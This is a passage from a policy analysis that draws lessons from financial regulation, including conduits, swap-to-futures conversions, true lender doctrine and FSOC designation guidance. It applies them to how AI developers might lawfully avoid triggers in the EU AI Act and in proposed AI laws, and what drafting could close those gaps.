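Employment tests apply to one working relationship at a time, while financial regulators deal with whole markets. They can regulate an activity, such as lending, wherever it takes place, or regulate the banks, insurers and funds that carry it out. They have tried both approaches for decades, and Ball and Ramakrishnan also draw on that experience for AI. Firms have found ways around both.

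### Rules on activities and rules on firms

*Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022) classifies financial rules by what they constrain. An activity-based rule limits one activity, using figures from that activity alone. For example, if a regulator caps mortgages at 80% of a home's value, no lender may lend more than $160,000 on a $200,000 house, whatever its other business.

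An entity-based rule limits a combination of activities within one firm. The main example is a bank's capital requirement. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The amount required depends on how risky the bank's assets are as a whole, so the rule links how the bank funds itself to what it lends.

Classifying a rule as activity-based or entity-based describes what the rule requires, and a rule of one kind can have a trigger of the other. A cap on mortgages limits an activity, but Borio and colleagues note that such caps may in practice apply only to banks. A borrower who wants more than the cap allows could then go to a lender that isn't a bank.

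An activity rule is the better choice if disruption of the activity would itself cause the crisis and the regulator can prevent this without considering the rest of the firm. For example, if a payment company's computers fail, shops that rely on it can't take payments, whether or not the company also sells insurance. The regulator can require backup systems without knowing anything about the insurance business.

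Entity rules work better when the danger comes from a firm's combination of activities. Suppose a firm called Larch borrows $95 overnight, adds $5 of its own and buys $100 of 30-year mortgages. Both activities are ordinary. But if Larch's lenders refuse to renew their loans, it has to sell the mortgages at once, and if they fetch only $94, it cannot repay what it owes. Separate rules on mortgages and borrowing would not cover this risk, because it depends on both Larch's borrowing and how quickly it could sell its mortgages.

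Much of finance consists of such combinations, so Borio and colleagues put entity rules at the core of regulation for financial stability. They also recommend combining them with activity rules. For example, a mortgage cap reduces losses, and a capital requirement helps the bank survive the losses that still occur.

Official labels do not reliably show whether a rule is activity-based or entity-based. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, described its approach to investment funds as activity-based. But the main requirements for mutual funds, on liquidity and borrowing, are entity-based because they apply to each fund's whole balance sheet.

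### "Same activity, same risk, same regulation"

Many regulators want the same rules for everyone who does the same thing. Michelle Bowman of the US Federal Reserve said in American Banker's *The need for nonbank regulation is a consensus issue for the Fed* that it "really shouldn't matter where that activity is taking place". Paech's *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* similarly recommends that rules for AI and digital platforms follow economic substance, so that activities with the same function and risks get the same treatment whatever firms call them. Regulators could then close gaps without waiting for new legislation.

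The same activity can carry different risks in different firms. A bank that funds a mortgage with deposits may face a run, because depositors can ask for their money at any time. A fund whose investors have committed their money for ten years doesn't face that risk, even if it makes an identical loan. A common disclosure rule makes sense because the borrower needs the same honest explanation of the interest rate from both lenders, but a common liquidity rule would ignore the difference in how they are funded.

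Borio and colleagues therefore object that the slogan does not specify whether the risk is the failure of a firm, of one activity or of several activities. They also object that the words "same activity" assume that an activity rule is suitable. They would shorten the slogan to "same risk" and add that the regulation must be of the same type, activity-based or entity-based.

An activity rule does not necessarily put competitors on equal terms either. If one company handles 60% of a country's card payments and another handles 1%, a failure at the larger one would do far more damage. A rule designed to protect the whole system would therefore be stricter for the larger company, even though both do the same thing. *Fintech regulation* (2021) reaches a related conclusion about technology companies that enter finance. It finds limited scope for giving them the same rules as banks without sacrificing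 more important goals, and a strong case for more entity-based rules.

Borio and colleagues would start with activity rules for large technology groups and then add entity rules, because the failure of a group that provides many services could have wide effects. They suggest that such a group might have to put its financial business in separate subsidiaries, so that financial rules would not apply to a search engine. Regulators would still have to make sure that trouble at the parent did not bring down those subsidiaries.

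The slogan suits AI duties tied to a particular use, such as explaining a rejection to a job applicant, better than it suits duties to protect a laboratory. Paech also points out that after 2008 financial supervisors could at least agree that they wanted stability, whereas regulators of digital technology disagree about how to weigh privacy, competition, free expression and innovation. These regulators may therefore disagree about which risks are the same.

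### What activity rules miss

*Regulating Entities and Activities* (Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz, 2019) argues that activity rules alone would not have prevented the failures of 2008. The paper deals with systemic risk, the danger that one firm's trouble spreads through the financial system, and with non-banks, which are financial firms other than ordinary commercial banks, such as insurers and investment banks.

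Their main example is the insurance group AIG, which nearly failed because problems in its derivatives business and its securities lending made each other worse. AIG had sold other firms protection against losses on mortgage securities, and it had to hand over more cash as those securities fell in value. It had also lent out bonds for cash and invested much of that cash in mortgage securities. When the borrowers returned the bonds and wanted their cash back, AIG could not easily raise it. Falling house prices caused both demands for cash at the same time.

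Suppose an insurer has $10 billion in cash and runs two activities, each of which could require $7 billion in a bad month. A regulator who checks each activity separately would find enough cash both times. If both had a bad month at once, the insurer would need $14 billion and be $4 billion short. Separate rules could prevent this only if they stopped the insurer from counting the same cash twice, and someone would have to look at the whole firm to check that they did.

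The investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers also combined several activities. They used several kinds of short-term borrowing to hold mortgage securities that they could not sell quickly. Kress and colleagues think regulators could hardly have listed every dangerous form of borrowing in advance, partly because firms keep inventing new ones to get around the rules. They think it is much easier to identify dangerous firms.

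That last claim is debatable. The three scholars acknowledge that nobody agrees on how to identify which non-banks could spread a crisis, and that a firm's size is relevant but not decisive. Before 2008, the Office of Thrift Supervision already supervised the whole AIG group, but it mainly oversaw savings banks. The history therefore supports looking at the whole firm, but it also shows that an entity-based regime can fail if the supervisor lacks the right expertise.

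Kress and colleagues want to regulate both activities and entities, because entity rules can miss risks that many small firms create together. If 200 small funds owned the same bonds and all sold them in the same week, they could cause a crash that supervising the largest firms would not prevent. A rule on how any fund may hold or finance those bonds might prevent it. AI could have a similar problem if hundreds of employers used hiring tools with the same flaw, since no single employer would look important.

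### Similar constraints for similar activities

In *Congruent Financial Regulation*, Metrick and Tarullo (2021) propose that regulators use economically similar tools for economically similar activities, inside and outside banks, without having to supervise every firm as a bank. This principle lies between identical rules and separate regimes. The current arrangement differs from this proposal. They cite the legal scholar Howell Jackson, who observed in 1999 that the rules for a financial business depended more on how the law classified the institution than on the nature and risks of the business.

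One of Metrick and Tarullo's tools is a minimum haircut on repos. A repo is a short-term loan secured on bonds, and the haircut is the gap between the bonds' value and the amount lent. If the minimum haircut is 2%, a fund that buys $100 of bonds can borrow at most $98 against them and must put up $2 of its own money. It can therefore hold no more than $50 of these bonds for each dollar of its own. A bank's capital requirement limits borrowing across the whole bank, while the haircut limits borrowing in each transaction, whoever the borrower is. Metrick and Tarullo would coordinate the two limits.

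Metrick and Tarullo cite as evidence the market for US government bonds in March 2020, when heavy selling disrupted what is usually one of the world's safest markets. They observe that banks, which had faced stricter rules since the 2008 crisis, were a source of stability. But those rules had also encouraged traditional banking business to move to less regulated firms, where risks built up. The Federal Reserve intervened on a huge scale in 2020 and banks benefited from that too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

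### How mortgage lending left the banks

Firms can escape either a rule that covers one type of firm or a rule that covers one activity, as the IMF (2014) illustrates with a grid of four activities and three types of firm. If a rule covers only one type of firm, an activity can move to another type. If it covers only one activity, the same firms can switch to another activity. Using both kinds of rule together closes these gaps, except where an uncovered firm carries out an uncovered activity.

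American mortgage lending has shifted from banks to shadow banks, meaning lenders that do not take deposits and therefore escape most banking rules. Shadow banks' share of new home loans rose from roughly 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015 (Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, 2018).

Regulation was only one possible reason, since online lenders also had better technology. To separate the causes, the four economists studied four changes that increased the burden on banks: higher capital requirements, harsher treatment of the right to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over past lending, and the closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which moved its banks to a stricter regulator. Each change affected some local markets more than others, because different banks lent in each. The economists compared how lending changed in the more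 and less affected markets.

In all four comparisons, banks retreated further where the burden grew more, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. In the economists' model of the mortgage market, regulation accounts for about 60% of the shadow banks' growth and technology for about 30%. The local comparisons are stronger evidence than these percentages, which depend on the model's assumptions about how borrowers choose a lender.

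Shadow banks sold most of their loans soon after making them, often to the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so much of the default risk went elsewhere. Some of the move to shadow banks was therefore not regulatory arbitrage in the narrow sense, where risk stays much the same. But the study shows that a rule on one type of firm can shrink that firm's business without shrinking the activity. If an AI law covered only companies registered as AI developers, the training of large models could move to cloud companies or hedge funds in the same way.

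### A hundred dollars of loans in a conduit

Banks can also move an activity to a less visible entity while keeping the risk. Before 2007, many set up conduits, separate legal entities that bought loans and other assets. A conduit raised the money by selling commercial paper, short-term debt that investors typically held for a few weeks. The assets had to be financed for years, so the conduit constantly needed investors to buy new paper.

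Investors were willing to buy the paper because the bank usually promised to step in if the conduit could not sell more, a promise banks called a liquidity guarantee. Acharya (2021), in *Congruent Financial Regulation*, lists such credit lines among the links between banks and shadow banks. The guarantee was supposed to cover a shortage of buyers, not bad loans, but the paper matured so quickly that investors could take their money out before the loans formally defaulted, leaving the bank with the assets.

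Suppose a bank makes $100 of ordinary business loans. If it kept them, it usually needed 8% capital, or $8. If a conduit held the loans under the bank's liquidity guarantee, American rules from 2004 counted only a tenth of the guaranteed amount, so the bank needed $0.80. Before 2004, the rules generally required no capital for a guarantee of less than a year. If the loans then lost $5 in value, investors stopped buying the conduit's commercial paper, and the bank had to take the loans back at $100, the bank would bear the $5 loss.

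| | Loans kept by the bank | Loans in a guaranteed conduit |
|---|---|---|
| Capital required | $8.00 | $0.80 |
| Loss to the bank | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Loss to outside investors | None | None |
| Required capital minus the loss | $3.00 | −$4.20 |

The bank bears the same loss in both cases, but in the second it has set aside too little to cover it. The remaining $4.20 has to come from capital that supports the bank's other business. If that capital isn't enough, the bank's creditors or taxpayers pay. With $8 of capital, the bank could guarantee $1,000 of loans in conduits, ten times the amount it could hold itself.

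In *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013), Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez examined how this worked. They collected data on conduits, the banks behind them and the type of guarantee each bank gave, and tracked what happened when investors fled in August 2007. At the peak, conduits had $1.3 trillion of commercial paper outstanding. Banks mostly chose guarantees that reduced their capital requirements, and banks with less capital used them more. About 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008, so nearly all the investors got their money back and the losses stayed with the banks.

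A comparison between countries suggests that better drafting could have prevented this. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in a guaranteed conduit as for assets on the bank's own books, and their banks did not set up such conduits. Two countries are a small sample, and their banks differed in other ways, but this is what one would expect if the lower capital charge was the main attraction of conduits elsewhere.

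Acharya quotes a rule of thumb from the economist Larry White that risk moves through the financial sector until it reaches the balance sheet with the lowest capital requirement. The conduits, however, only appeared to take risk from the banks. An AI company could do the same by moving training to a separate firm while agreeing to pay its costs, take its results and cover its losses. A regulator would miss this arrangement if it looked only at who owned the chips, but could find it by examining what the two firms had promised each other.

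### Firms that stop below a threshold

Some firms avoid a rule by staying small. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examines companies in France, where many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and to follow extra procedures before large layoffs. Without such a threshold, the number of firms should fall gradually as size increases, but one year's manufacturing data showed more than 400 firms with 49 employees and only about 160 with 50.

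The economists used firm records from 1995 to 2007 and a model of how productive managers choose the size of their firms. They estimated that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. Assuming French wages are slow to adjust, they put the cost to the economy at 3.4% of national income, mostly because good firms stayed too small and fewer people had jobs. If wages could fall freely, the cost would be 1.3%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on an assumption about wages, but the cluster of firms at 49 employees is visible in the raw data.

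Some of those firms may have had more than 49 employees. Askenazy, Breda, Moreau and Pecheu found in a 2022 policy note that the cluster is large in figures that companies report themselves for tax purposes but much smaller in payroll records. This suggests many firms misreported their size instead of limiting it. A gradual increase in duties would reduce the incentive to stop growing at 49, whereas using independent records would address misreporting.

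A frontier AI company probably has less reason to keep its revenue just below $500 million, since the duties above that threshold cost little compared with the value of another year's growth. Training compute is easier to adjust than revenue. A developer planning a run of 1.05×10^26 FLOP could cut it by 5%, to just under 10^26, and lose very little capability.

### Swaps that became futures

Rules on activities have to define the activity, and firms can redesign a product until it fits a different definition. A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, for example a fixed price for natural gas in return for its future market price. A future can produce almost the same gains and losses, but it is a standard contract that trades on an exchange. After the 2008 crisis, Congress imposed new rules on swaps through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, while futures already had their own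 rules.

From 12 October 2012, firms had to count their swap dealing towards a threshold. Any firm that dealt in more than $8 billion of swaps in a year had to register as a swap dealer and accept new duties. On 15 October, the exchange operator IntercontinentalExchange converted its cleared energy swaps into futures, which did not count towards the threshold. Its rival CME made similar changes.

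Suppose an energy company deals in $9 billion of gas swaps a year. If $5 billion of this business becomes futures, only $4 billion counts, and the company doesn't have to register. Its customers still get protection against changes in the gas price, and the company still takes the other side of their trades.

The conversion was less harmful than the conduits, even though it looks like pure relabelling. Futures trade under strict rules, and both sides must post collateral with a clearing house, which stands between them and pays if either defaults. The swaps in question already went through a clearing house. So the traders escaped dealer registration but remained in a regulated market. The case is good evidence that firms respond quickly when rules treat two similar products differently, but weaker evidence that the public lost much protection.

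### Removing a guarantee

American banks escaped some swap rules without changing the swaps themselves. In July 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most swaps, published guidance on trades outside the United States. Under that guidance, many CFTC requirements applied to a bank's foreign subsidiary if the American parent guaranteed the subsidiary's swaps, but they did not apply to most trades between an unguaranteed subsidiary and other foreign firms.

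Several large banks then removed the guarantees. Suppose an American bank's London subsidiary sells an interest-rate swap to a German manufacturer. If the parent guarantees the swap, the manufacturer can claim against the parent when the subsidiary fails. Without the guarantee, it can claim only against the subsidiary, and many of the American rules no longer apply, even though the traders, computer systems and terms of the swap may be the same.

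The change had some substance, because the manufacturer lost a legal right and the parent lost a legal obligation. But a parent may rescue its subsidiary anyway, to protect its reputation or its own investment. In December 2007 Citigroup took on $49 billion in assets from seven investment vehicles, although it had no contractual duty to. Removing a guarantee therefore removes less risk from the United States than a reader of the legal documents would expect.

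The CFTC later changed the test for part of its rules. Its 2016 rule on collateral for swaps that do not go through a clearing house covers a foreign subsidiary if the American parent's consolidated accounts include the subsidiary's results, with or without a guarantee. A bank can delete a guarantee much more easily than it can stop owning its London business. Common-control clauses in AI law rely on the same idea.

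In both swap cases the rule nominally covered an activity, but whether it applied depended on a formal feature. That feature was the type of contract for energy trades and the guarantee for foreign trades. The EU AI Act has the same weakness because it relies on a system's stated purpose.

### Who is the true lender?

American courts have developed a test for arrangements in which one firm does business in another's name. Many states cap the interest on consumer loans, but federal law lets a bank charge borrowers in any state the rate its home state allows. A financial technology company, or fintech, that isn't a bank has to follow the law of each borrower's state. It can try to avoid the caps by having a bank in a state without a cap issue the loans.

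In a typical arrangement, the fintech finds the borrower, runs the website and decides who qualifies under standards the bank has approved. The bank puts its name on the contract, pays out the money and sells all or most of the loan to the fintech a few days later. The state's interest rate cap does not apply if the bank is the lender, but the loan may be illegal if the fintech is.

Courts that apply the true lender test look beyond the contract, and many ask who has the predominant economic interest in the loan. Suppose a bank lends $1,000, then sells 95% of the loan to a fintech two days later. If the borrower never pays, the bank loses $50 and the fintech loses $950. The fintech would also collect 95% of the interest, so under this test it is the lender.

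In 2014, West Virginia's highest court upheld such a finding against CashCall, which arranged loans through a South Dakota bank. CashCall bought the loans within days and had promised to protect the bank against losses, so the bank took almost no risk.

Other courts look at who made the loan on paper, and the federal government briefly adopted that view. In October 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a rule under which a bank was the true lender if the loan agreement named it as the lender or if it funded the loan. Anyone could apply this test by reading the contract or checking who sent the money. But the bank would have counted as the true lender in almost every such partnership, and Congress repealed the rule in June 2021. Illinois took the opposite approach that year with a law that treats a company as the lender if it meets any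 of several conditions, one of which is holding the predominant economic interest in the loan.

The economic test is harder to escape than the paper one, though not impossible. If the bank kept 60% of each loan, it would lose $600 on a default and the fintech $400. The bank would then have a strong reason to check whether borrowers could repay, which is some of the care that the law is meant to encourage in lenders. But borrowers would still pay a rate above their own state's cap. The partners might also hide the bank's lack of risk in a side agreement, such as a promise by the fintech to refund the bank's losses, so a court has to consider all the contracts between them together.

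The main drawback is uncertainty. Neither partner knows in advance how a court will weigh the bank's share, its control over lending standards and the fintech's fees. An investor who buys the loans may discover years later that they were void. Colorado reduced this problem in a 2020 settlement with two fintech lenders, Avant and Marlette, and their partner banks. The settlement let the partnerships continue if they met conditions including a maximum annual rate of 36%.

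The same test would probably make Cedar, rather than Birch, responsible for the fine-tuned model, because Cedar commissioned the work and stands to profit from it. But economic interest is a poor guide to who can prevent an accident. An investor might receive 90% of a model's profits without knowing anything about how it works. The test is therefore more useful for deciding who should pay than for deciding who should run the safety tests.

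### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

US policy has shifted several times on whether to begin with firms or activities. The Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the main financial regulators under the Treasury Secretary. The Council can designate a non-bank company for supervision by the Federal Reserve if the company's financial distress, or the nature, size or mix of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, must vote for the designation.

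The Council's powers over activities are much weaker. It can recommend that another regulator adopt a rule, but the regulator may refuse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk*, the Council had recommended activity rules on systemic risk only once, for money market funds in 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted reforms in 2014, which Kress and colleagues describe as less aggressive than the Council's proposals.

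The Council used its power over firms more in its early years. It designated AIG, Prudential, GE Capital and MetLife in 2013 and 2014. MetLife challenged its designation in federal court and won in 2016. The Council released GE Capital in 2016, AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Dismantling Nonbank SIFI Regulation Is a Serious Mistake* (2018) recounts.

GE Capital's release from supervision shows an entity trigger working well. The company more than halved its assets and relied less on short-term borrowing, so it was released largely because it had become less dangerous, not through regulatory arbitrage.

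In December 2019 the Council adopted guidance that put activities first. It would work with existing regulators to deal with a risky product or practice wherever it occurred, and consider designating a company only if that failed. According to the Federal Register (2026), the Council chose this order because singling out a company could distort competition and because existing regulators generally knew more about the firms and products concerned. The Council also promised that, before designating a company, it would compare the costs with the benefits and assess how likely the company was to get into serious financial trouble.

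The estimated likelihood of failure can decide whether designating a company for supervision is worthwhile. Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $1 trillion, Federal Reserve supervision would halve the chance of failure, and supervision would cost $500 million a year. If the annual chance of failure is 1%, the expected benefit is $5 billion a year, well above the cost. If it is 0.01%, the benefit is only $50 million a year, and designation is not worthwhile. The break-even point is 0.1%, and nobody can estimate such a small probability reliably. AIG had the highest possible credit rating until 2005, three years before it nearly collapsed.

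The Council reversed course in November 2023 with its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (FSOC, 2023). As the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) explains, it dropped the priority for activities, the cost-benefit test and the assessment of likelihood, and in these respects returned to the 2012 approach. The Council wanted to be free to choose the tool that suited each threat.

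The new guidance made designation easier, but no designation followed. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of government inspectors general, covers December 2019 to July 2024. In that period the Council selected no company for designation, and its committee on designations never met, although the committee's charter required quarterly meetings. The Council explained that the committee had no company to consider and that other committees were monitoring risks. The auditors accepted this and suggested changing the charter. The audit covers only about eight months after the 2023 guidance, so it provides little evidence of what that guidance could have achieved with more time.

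In March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose a return to the 2019 approach. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations* that the Council would look first at risks from activities across markets "rather than single out individual firms". The proposal restores the cost-benefit test and the assessment of how likely a firm is to fail, though the Federal Register text adds that the Council would not have to find failure reasonably likely. A threat would have to be capable of causing "severe damage" to the wider economy, which is a stricter standard than in 2023. The Council would also consider whether financial regulation poses a risk by holding back economic growth.

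Two further changes would apply before a designation. The Council could write to a regulator about a risk and ask for a written reply with a plan and a timetable. It would also tell a company under review how it could reduce the threat, and give it time to do so. This could produce more results like GE Capital's without years of formal supervision. But a company might reduce its risk only until the review ended, and the Federal Reserve would have no continuing power to check.

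Supporters see the cost-benefit test as a safeguard against unsuitable rules. Jonathan Gould, who heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and once worked on MetLife's case as a private lawyer, said in American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* that the test would let the Council ask whether bank-like regulation would reduce a company's risks. This is a fair question about an insurer because its customers usually cannot all withdraw their money at once.

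Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects that the Council would prioritize the approach for which it has the least power. Kress and colleagues made the same objection to the 2019 plan, warning that it would turn the Council into "a glorified think tank". They add that American financial regulation is too fragmented for activity rules to work well, because several agencies may each cover some of the firms doing an activity while none covers the rest. They would support a stronger activities-based approach if Congress created a single regulator with authority over all of those firms.

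The objection is convincing whether or not activity rules are better in principle, because a regulator can decline another regulator's written request. An AI law that focused primarily on uses would have the same weakness if its central agency could only advise the regulators of employment, medicine and banking, particularly for a use that none of them covered.

The proposal was still not final by autumn. U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) on the Council's 15 July meeting said that staff had presented the public comments and that work on the guidance would continue. At the next reported meeting, on 29 September, the Council approved its budget and earlier minutes, but *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) mentions no vote on the guidance. The 2023 version, which the Council had voted unanimously to propose replacing, therefore apparently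 remained in force.

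## How could firms avoid each kind of AI trigger, and what drafting would stop them?

Regulators learned about bank conduits and stripped guarantees only after banks had used them. Yew and colleagues tried to identify similar tactics for the EU AI Act in advance, sorting lawful avoidance into three tiers by how much of the Act a firm escapes. In the first tier, a firm keeps its activity outside the Act's scope. In the second, the Act applies but the firm claims an exemption, much as Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. In the third, the firm aims for a category with lighter obligations, as Chrysler did when it designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules.

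They cite an estimate that compliance could add as much as 17% to development costs, and the heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, so a firm has a clear incentive to avoid the rules without breaking them. But most of their AI cases are hypothetical. In 2025 they found little documentation of firms avoiding the Act, and the high-risk duties still don't apply, so some of the conduct they predict would bring no benefit yet.

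| Route | Trigger it defeats | Seen in AI so far? | Clause that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the firm | Revenue or spending | No documented case | Add up companies under common control |
| Use a contractor | Training the model | No documented case | Cover whoever directs the work |
| Narrow the stated purpose | Intended purpose | Licences ban some high-risk uses, perhaps for safety | Count actual and foreseeable use |
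| Exclude a market | Supply in that market | Yes, with mixed motives | Follow the product, not the licence |
| Claim an open licence | Any duty with an open-source exemption | Disputed claims about one model family | Define openness by what users may do |
| Stay below a compute line | Training compute | Capable models fall below the lines, apparently for technical reasons | Let a regulator designate models |
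| Distil a larger model | Training compute | Common, but not shown to be avoidance | Count the larger model's training |
| Keep the model in-house | Release or sale | Developers hold models back, for various reasons | Start the duty at first internal use |
| Add a nominal reviewer | Automated decisions | No documented case under the AI Act | Ask whether the output influenced the decision |

### Licences that exclude Europe

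The best evidence since then comes from model licences. In July 2024 Meta said it would release a model that handles video, audio, images and text, but not in the EU. A spokesperson blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to RightsTech's *Meta won’t release its multimodal Llama AI model in the EU* (2024). Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* similarly gives no rights in the multimodal models to people domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there, although they may use products that contain the models.

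Meta's 2024 decision may not have been an attempt to avoid the AI Act, though it looks like one. The Decoder connected it to a dispute with privacy regulators, who had stopped Meta from training on EU customers' data without their explicit consent. Meta also planned to keep the text version of its largest Llama 3 model available in the EU. That would be an odd choice if it were trying to escape the Act, whose rules for general-purpose models cover text too.

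The exclusion is also narrower than it sounds. Under Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU may build a product on the multimodal models and sell it to European customers, even if it is an EU company's subsidiary, as long as its EU affiliates take no part in the development. If Cedar were French, it could not build a hiring tool on the model, but its American subsidiary could build one and sell it in France.

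That permission probably prevents the exclusion from keeping Meta outside the AI Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer stays outside only by clearly ruling out use in products sold in the EU, and Meta expressly allows it. On that reading, Meta is still the provider, and the restriction mainly hurts European developers. The law firm Weil's guide, *Are you a GPAI model provider*, advises American developers who want to stay outside the Act to exclude EU use by contract, which would go further than Meta did.

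Tencent, the Chinese technology company, did go further. The licence for its HunyuanImage 3.0 model (Tencent, 2025) does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. The United Kingdom had no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Act cannot fully explain these exclusions. In July 2026, Tencent released a newer model, Hy3, to developers worldwide under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence (Tencent, 2026). On the *Hy3* discussion page, a European user thanked the company for removing "the EU license blocks".

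The EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year by then. Tencent may have found them tolerable or doubted that anyone would enforce them. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable*, argues that offshore developers of open models face no meaningful consequences for ignoring the EU. If that is right, a foreign developer with little European business does not need an exclusion clause.

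Yew and colleagues describe a subtler way to leave a market. A firm runs its model abroad, has a person there read the output, and sends only that person's decision to Europe. The Act covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, but the firm could argue that its customers received a human decision. Google made a related argument in Illinois, claiming that a state law on biometric data did not apply to processing on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had uploaded the photographs from an Illinois internet address. An AI law could likewise base the duty on where the affected person is, such as a job applicant in Lyon, regardless of where the servers and reviewers are.

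No clause can make a foreign firm serve a market, though. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments and companies will have to trade off the risks of arbitrage and fragmented rules. Countries with similar interests might form clubs and agree on common rules, but Lancieri expects differences in their interests to hinder agreement.

### Open licences and smaller models

Meta has marketed Llama as open source. Willison, a software developer and blogger, finds it credible that the AI Act's exemption is part of the reason, though he is guessing at Meta's motive and notes that he is not a lawyer. At least the multimodal models would probably not count as open source under the Commission's criteria, because their licence denies rights to European companies and so does not let everyone use them.

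A developer could also choose a properly open licence and still share very little, for example by withholding documentation or publishing a model too expensive for almost anyone to run. Yew and colleagues want technical standards to specify what a developer has to open. But a better definition won't achieve much on its own if Cerqueira Da Costa is right that providers declare their own compliance and regulators cannot verify it.

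Distillation is harder to judge because firms have good reasons for it. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters that it had distilled from its larger Muse model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for running on a user's own computer, which protects privacy and reduces costs. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse Glimmer and presses Washington on open-weight AI* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has openly championed distillation. Nothing suggests that Meta was trying to stay below a threshold.

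Still, small models tend to fall below the thresholds. A common estimate of training compute is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. At that rate, training a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.7×10^24 FLOP, just over a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Whether the larger model's duties also apply to the smaller one depends partly on who distills it. If Alder distilled its own model, the smaller version might stay under Alder's existing duties, because the European Commission (2025) treats a provider's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle. A version with its own large training run might still count as new. If Cedar distilled the model, it would have to count the compute used to generate non-public training examples, but not the compute from Alder's original training.

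*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objects even to that smaller requirement. It calls it technically infeasible to isolate the compute used to generate the part of an artificial dataset that ends up in training. The Commission's rule partly avoids this problem by also counting discarded examples, so a developer can add up its computing jobs without tracing each example.

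Yew and colleagues also expect some developers to spread training over many devices, which makes the total compute hard to measure and gives the developer an excuse for not knowing it. A law could give developers a reason to keep adequate records by presuming that any developer without them has exceeded the threshold.

### Stated purposes, reviewers and in-house models

Providers have an incentive to be "unimaginative" about what customers might do with a system, as Yew and colleagues put it, because a customer who goes beyond the stated purpose may become the provider. Meta bans the use of Llama to operate critical infrastructure, and explains in its FAQ that an electricity company could not use the model to manage a city's grid. The AI Act treats some safety systems for electricity supply as high-risk, so the ban might move responsibility to a customer who ignores it, but it is also a sensible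 precaution. A regulator can't tell from the wording alone whether a ban is meant as a precaution or as a way to shift responsibility, so it should look at what the provider does once it learns that customers are ignoring the ban. If Cedar forbids customers to use its product for hiring but its support staff routinely help recruiters, hiring is one of the product's purposes.

Conversely, a firm might present an educational product as a general-purpose model, because the rules for models are lighter than those for high-risk systems. The Commission's draft guidelines would largely prevent this by treating a broadly marketed system with no exclusions as high-risk. Customers can change a system's behaviour with written instructions instead of retraining it, then argue that they have not substantially modified it. A test based on how far the behaviour changed would treat both methods alike.

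A firm could add a human reviewer and argue that its tool only gives advice, so it lacks the autonomy of an "AI system". This looks like a weak way to avoid the whole Act, because the definition includes "recommendations" and allows for varying levels of autonomy. It would work better under a law that covers only decisions made by machines. Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed rules that would apply only where AI is a "controlling" factor.

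Suppose Dale's system ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter has two hours to approve the list, or 7.2 seconds per applicant. Dale could say that she controls the decision, though people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice even when they have more time. Colorado's test would still cover Dale because it applies when the output was more than a minimal factor. Drafters could write a stricter clause that disregards any reviewer who lacks the time or information to disagree.

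A firm can avoid triggers based on release or sale by keeping its model in-house. Weil's guide says the AI Act generally does not apply to a model that a firm uses only internally. The European Commission's *General FAQ* narrows this exception by counting internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. Alder could probably still avoid the trigger while using an unreleased model to speed up its own research, where theft and sabotage are the main worries.

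However, legislators shouldn't discourage developers from holding a model back. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, discusses Anthropic's restraint in commercialising a model and asks whether this could become the norm. If the law requires the same tests before internal use as before release, it gives a developer no reason to prefer either.

### What the answering clauses do

Suppose Alder's group spends $1.8 billion a year on AI research, split equally among three companies. Each spends $600 million, so none reaches the $1 billion threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. They list several existing doctrines for dealing with such a split, which differ in how much a regulator has to prove.

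A common-control clause, like the one in the state frontier laws, is the simplest option, and here it would count the full $1.8 billion. The drafter still has to define control. American banking law treats ownership of 25% of a class of voting shares as control, and also lets the Federal Reserve find control where a smaller investor has a controlling influence. The integrated-enterprise test in American labour law depends on whether related companies share operations, management, control of labour relations, and ownership or financial control. This test is harder to avoid through paperwork but takes longer to apply.

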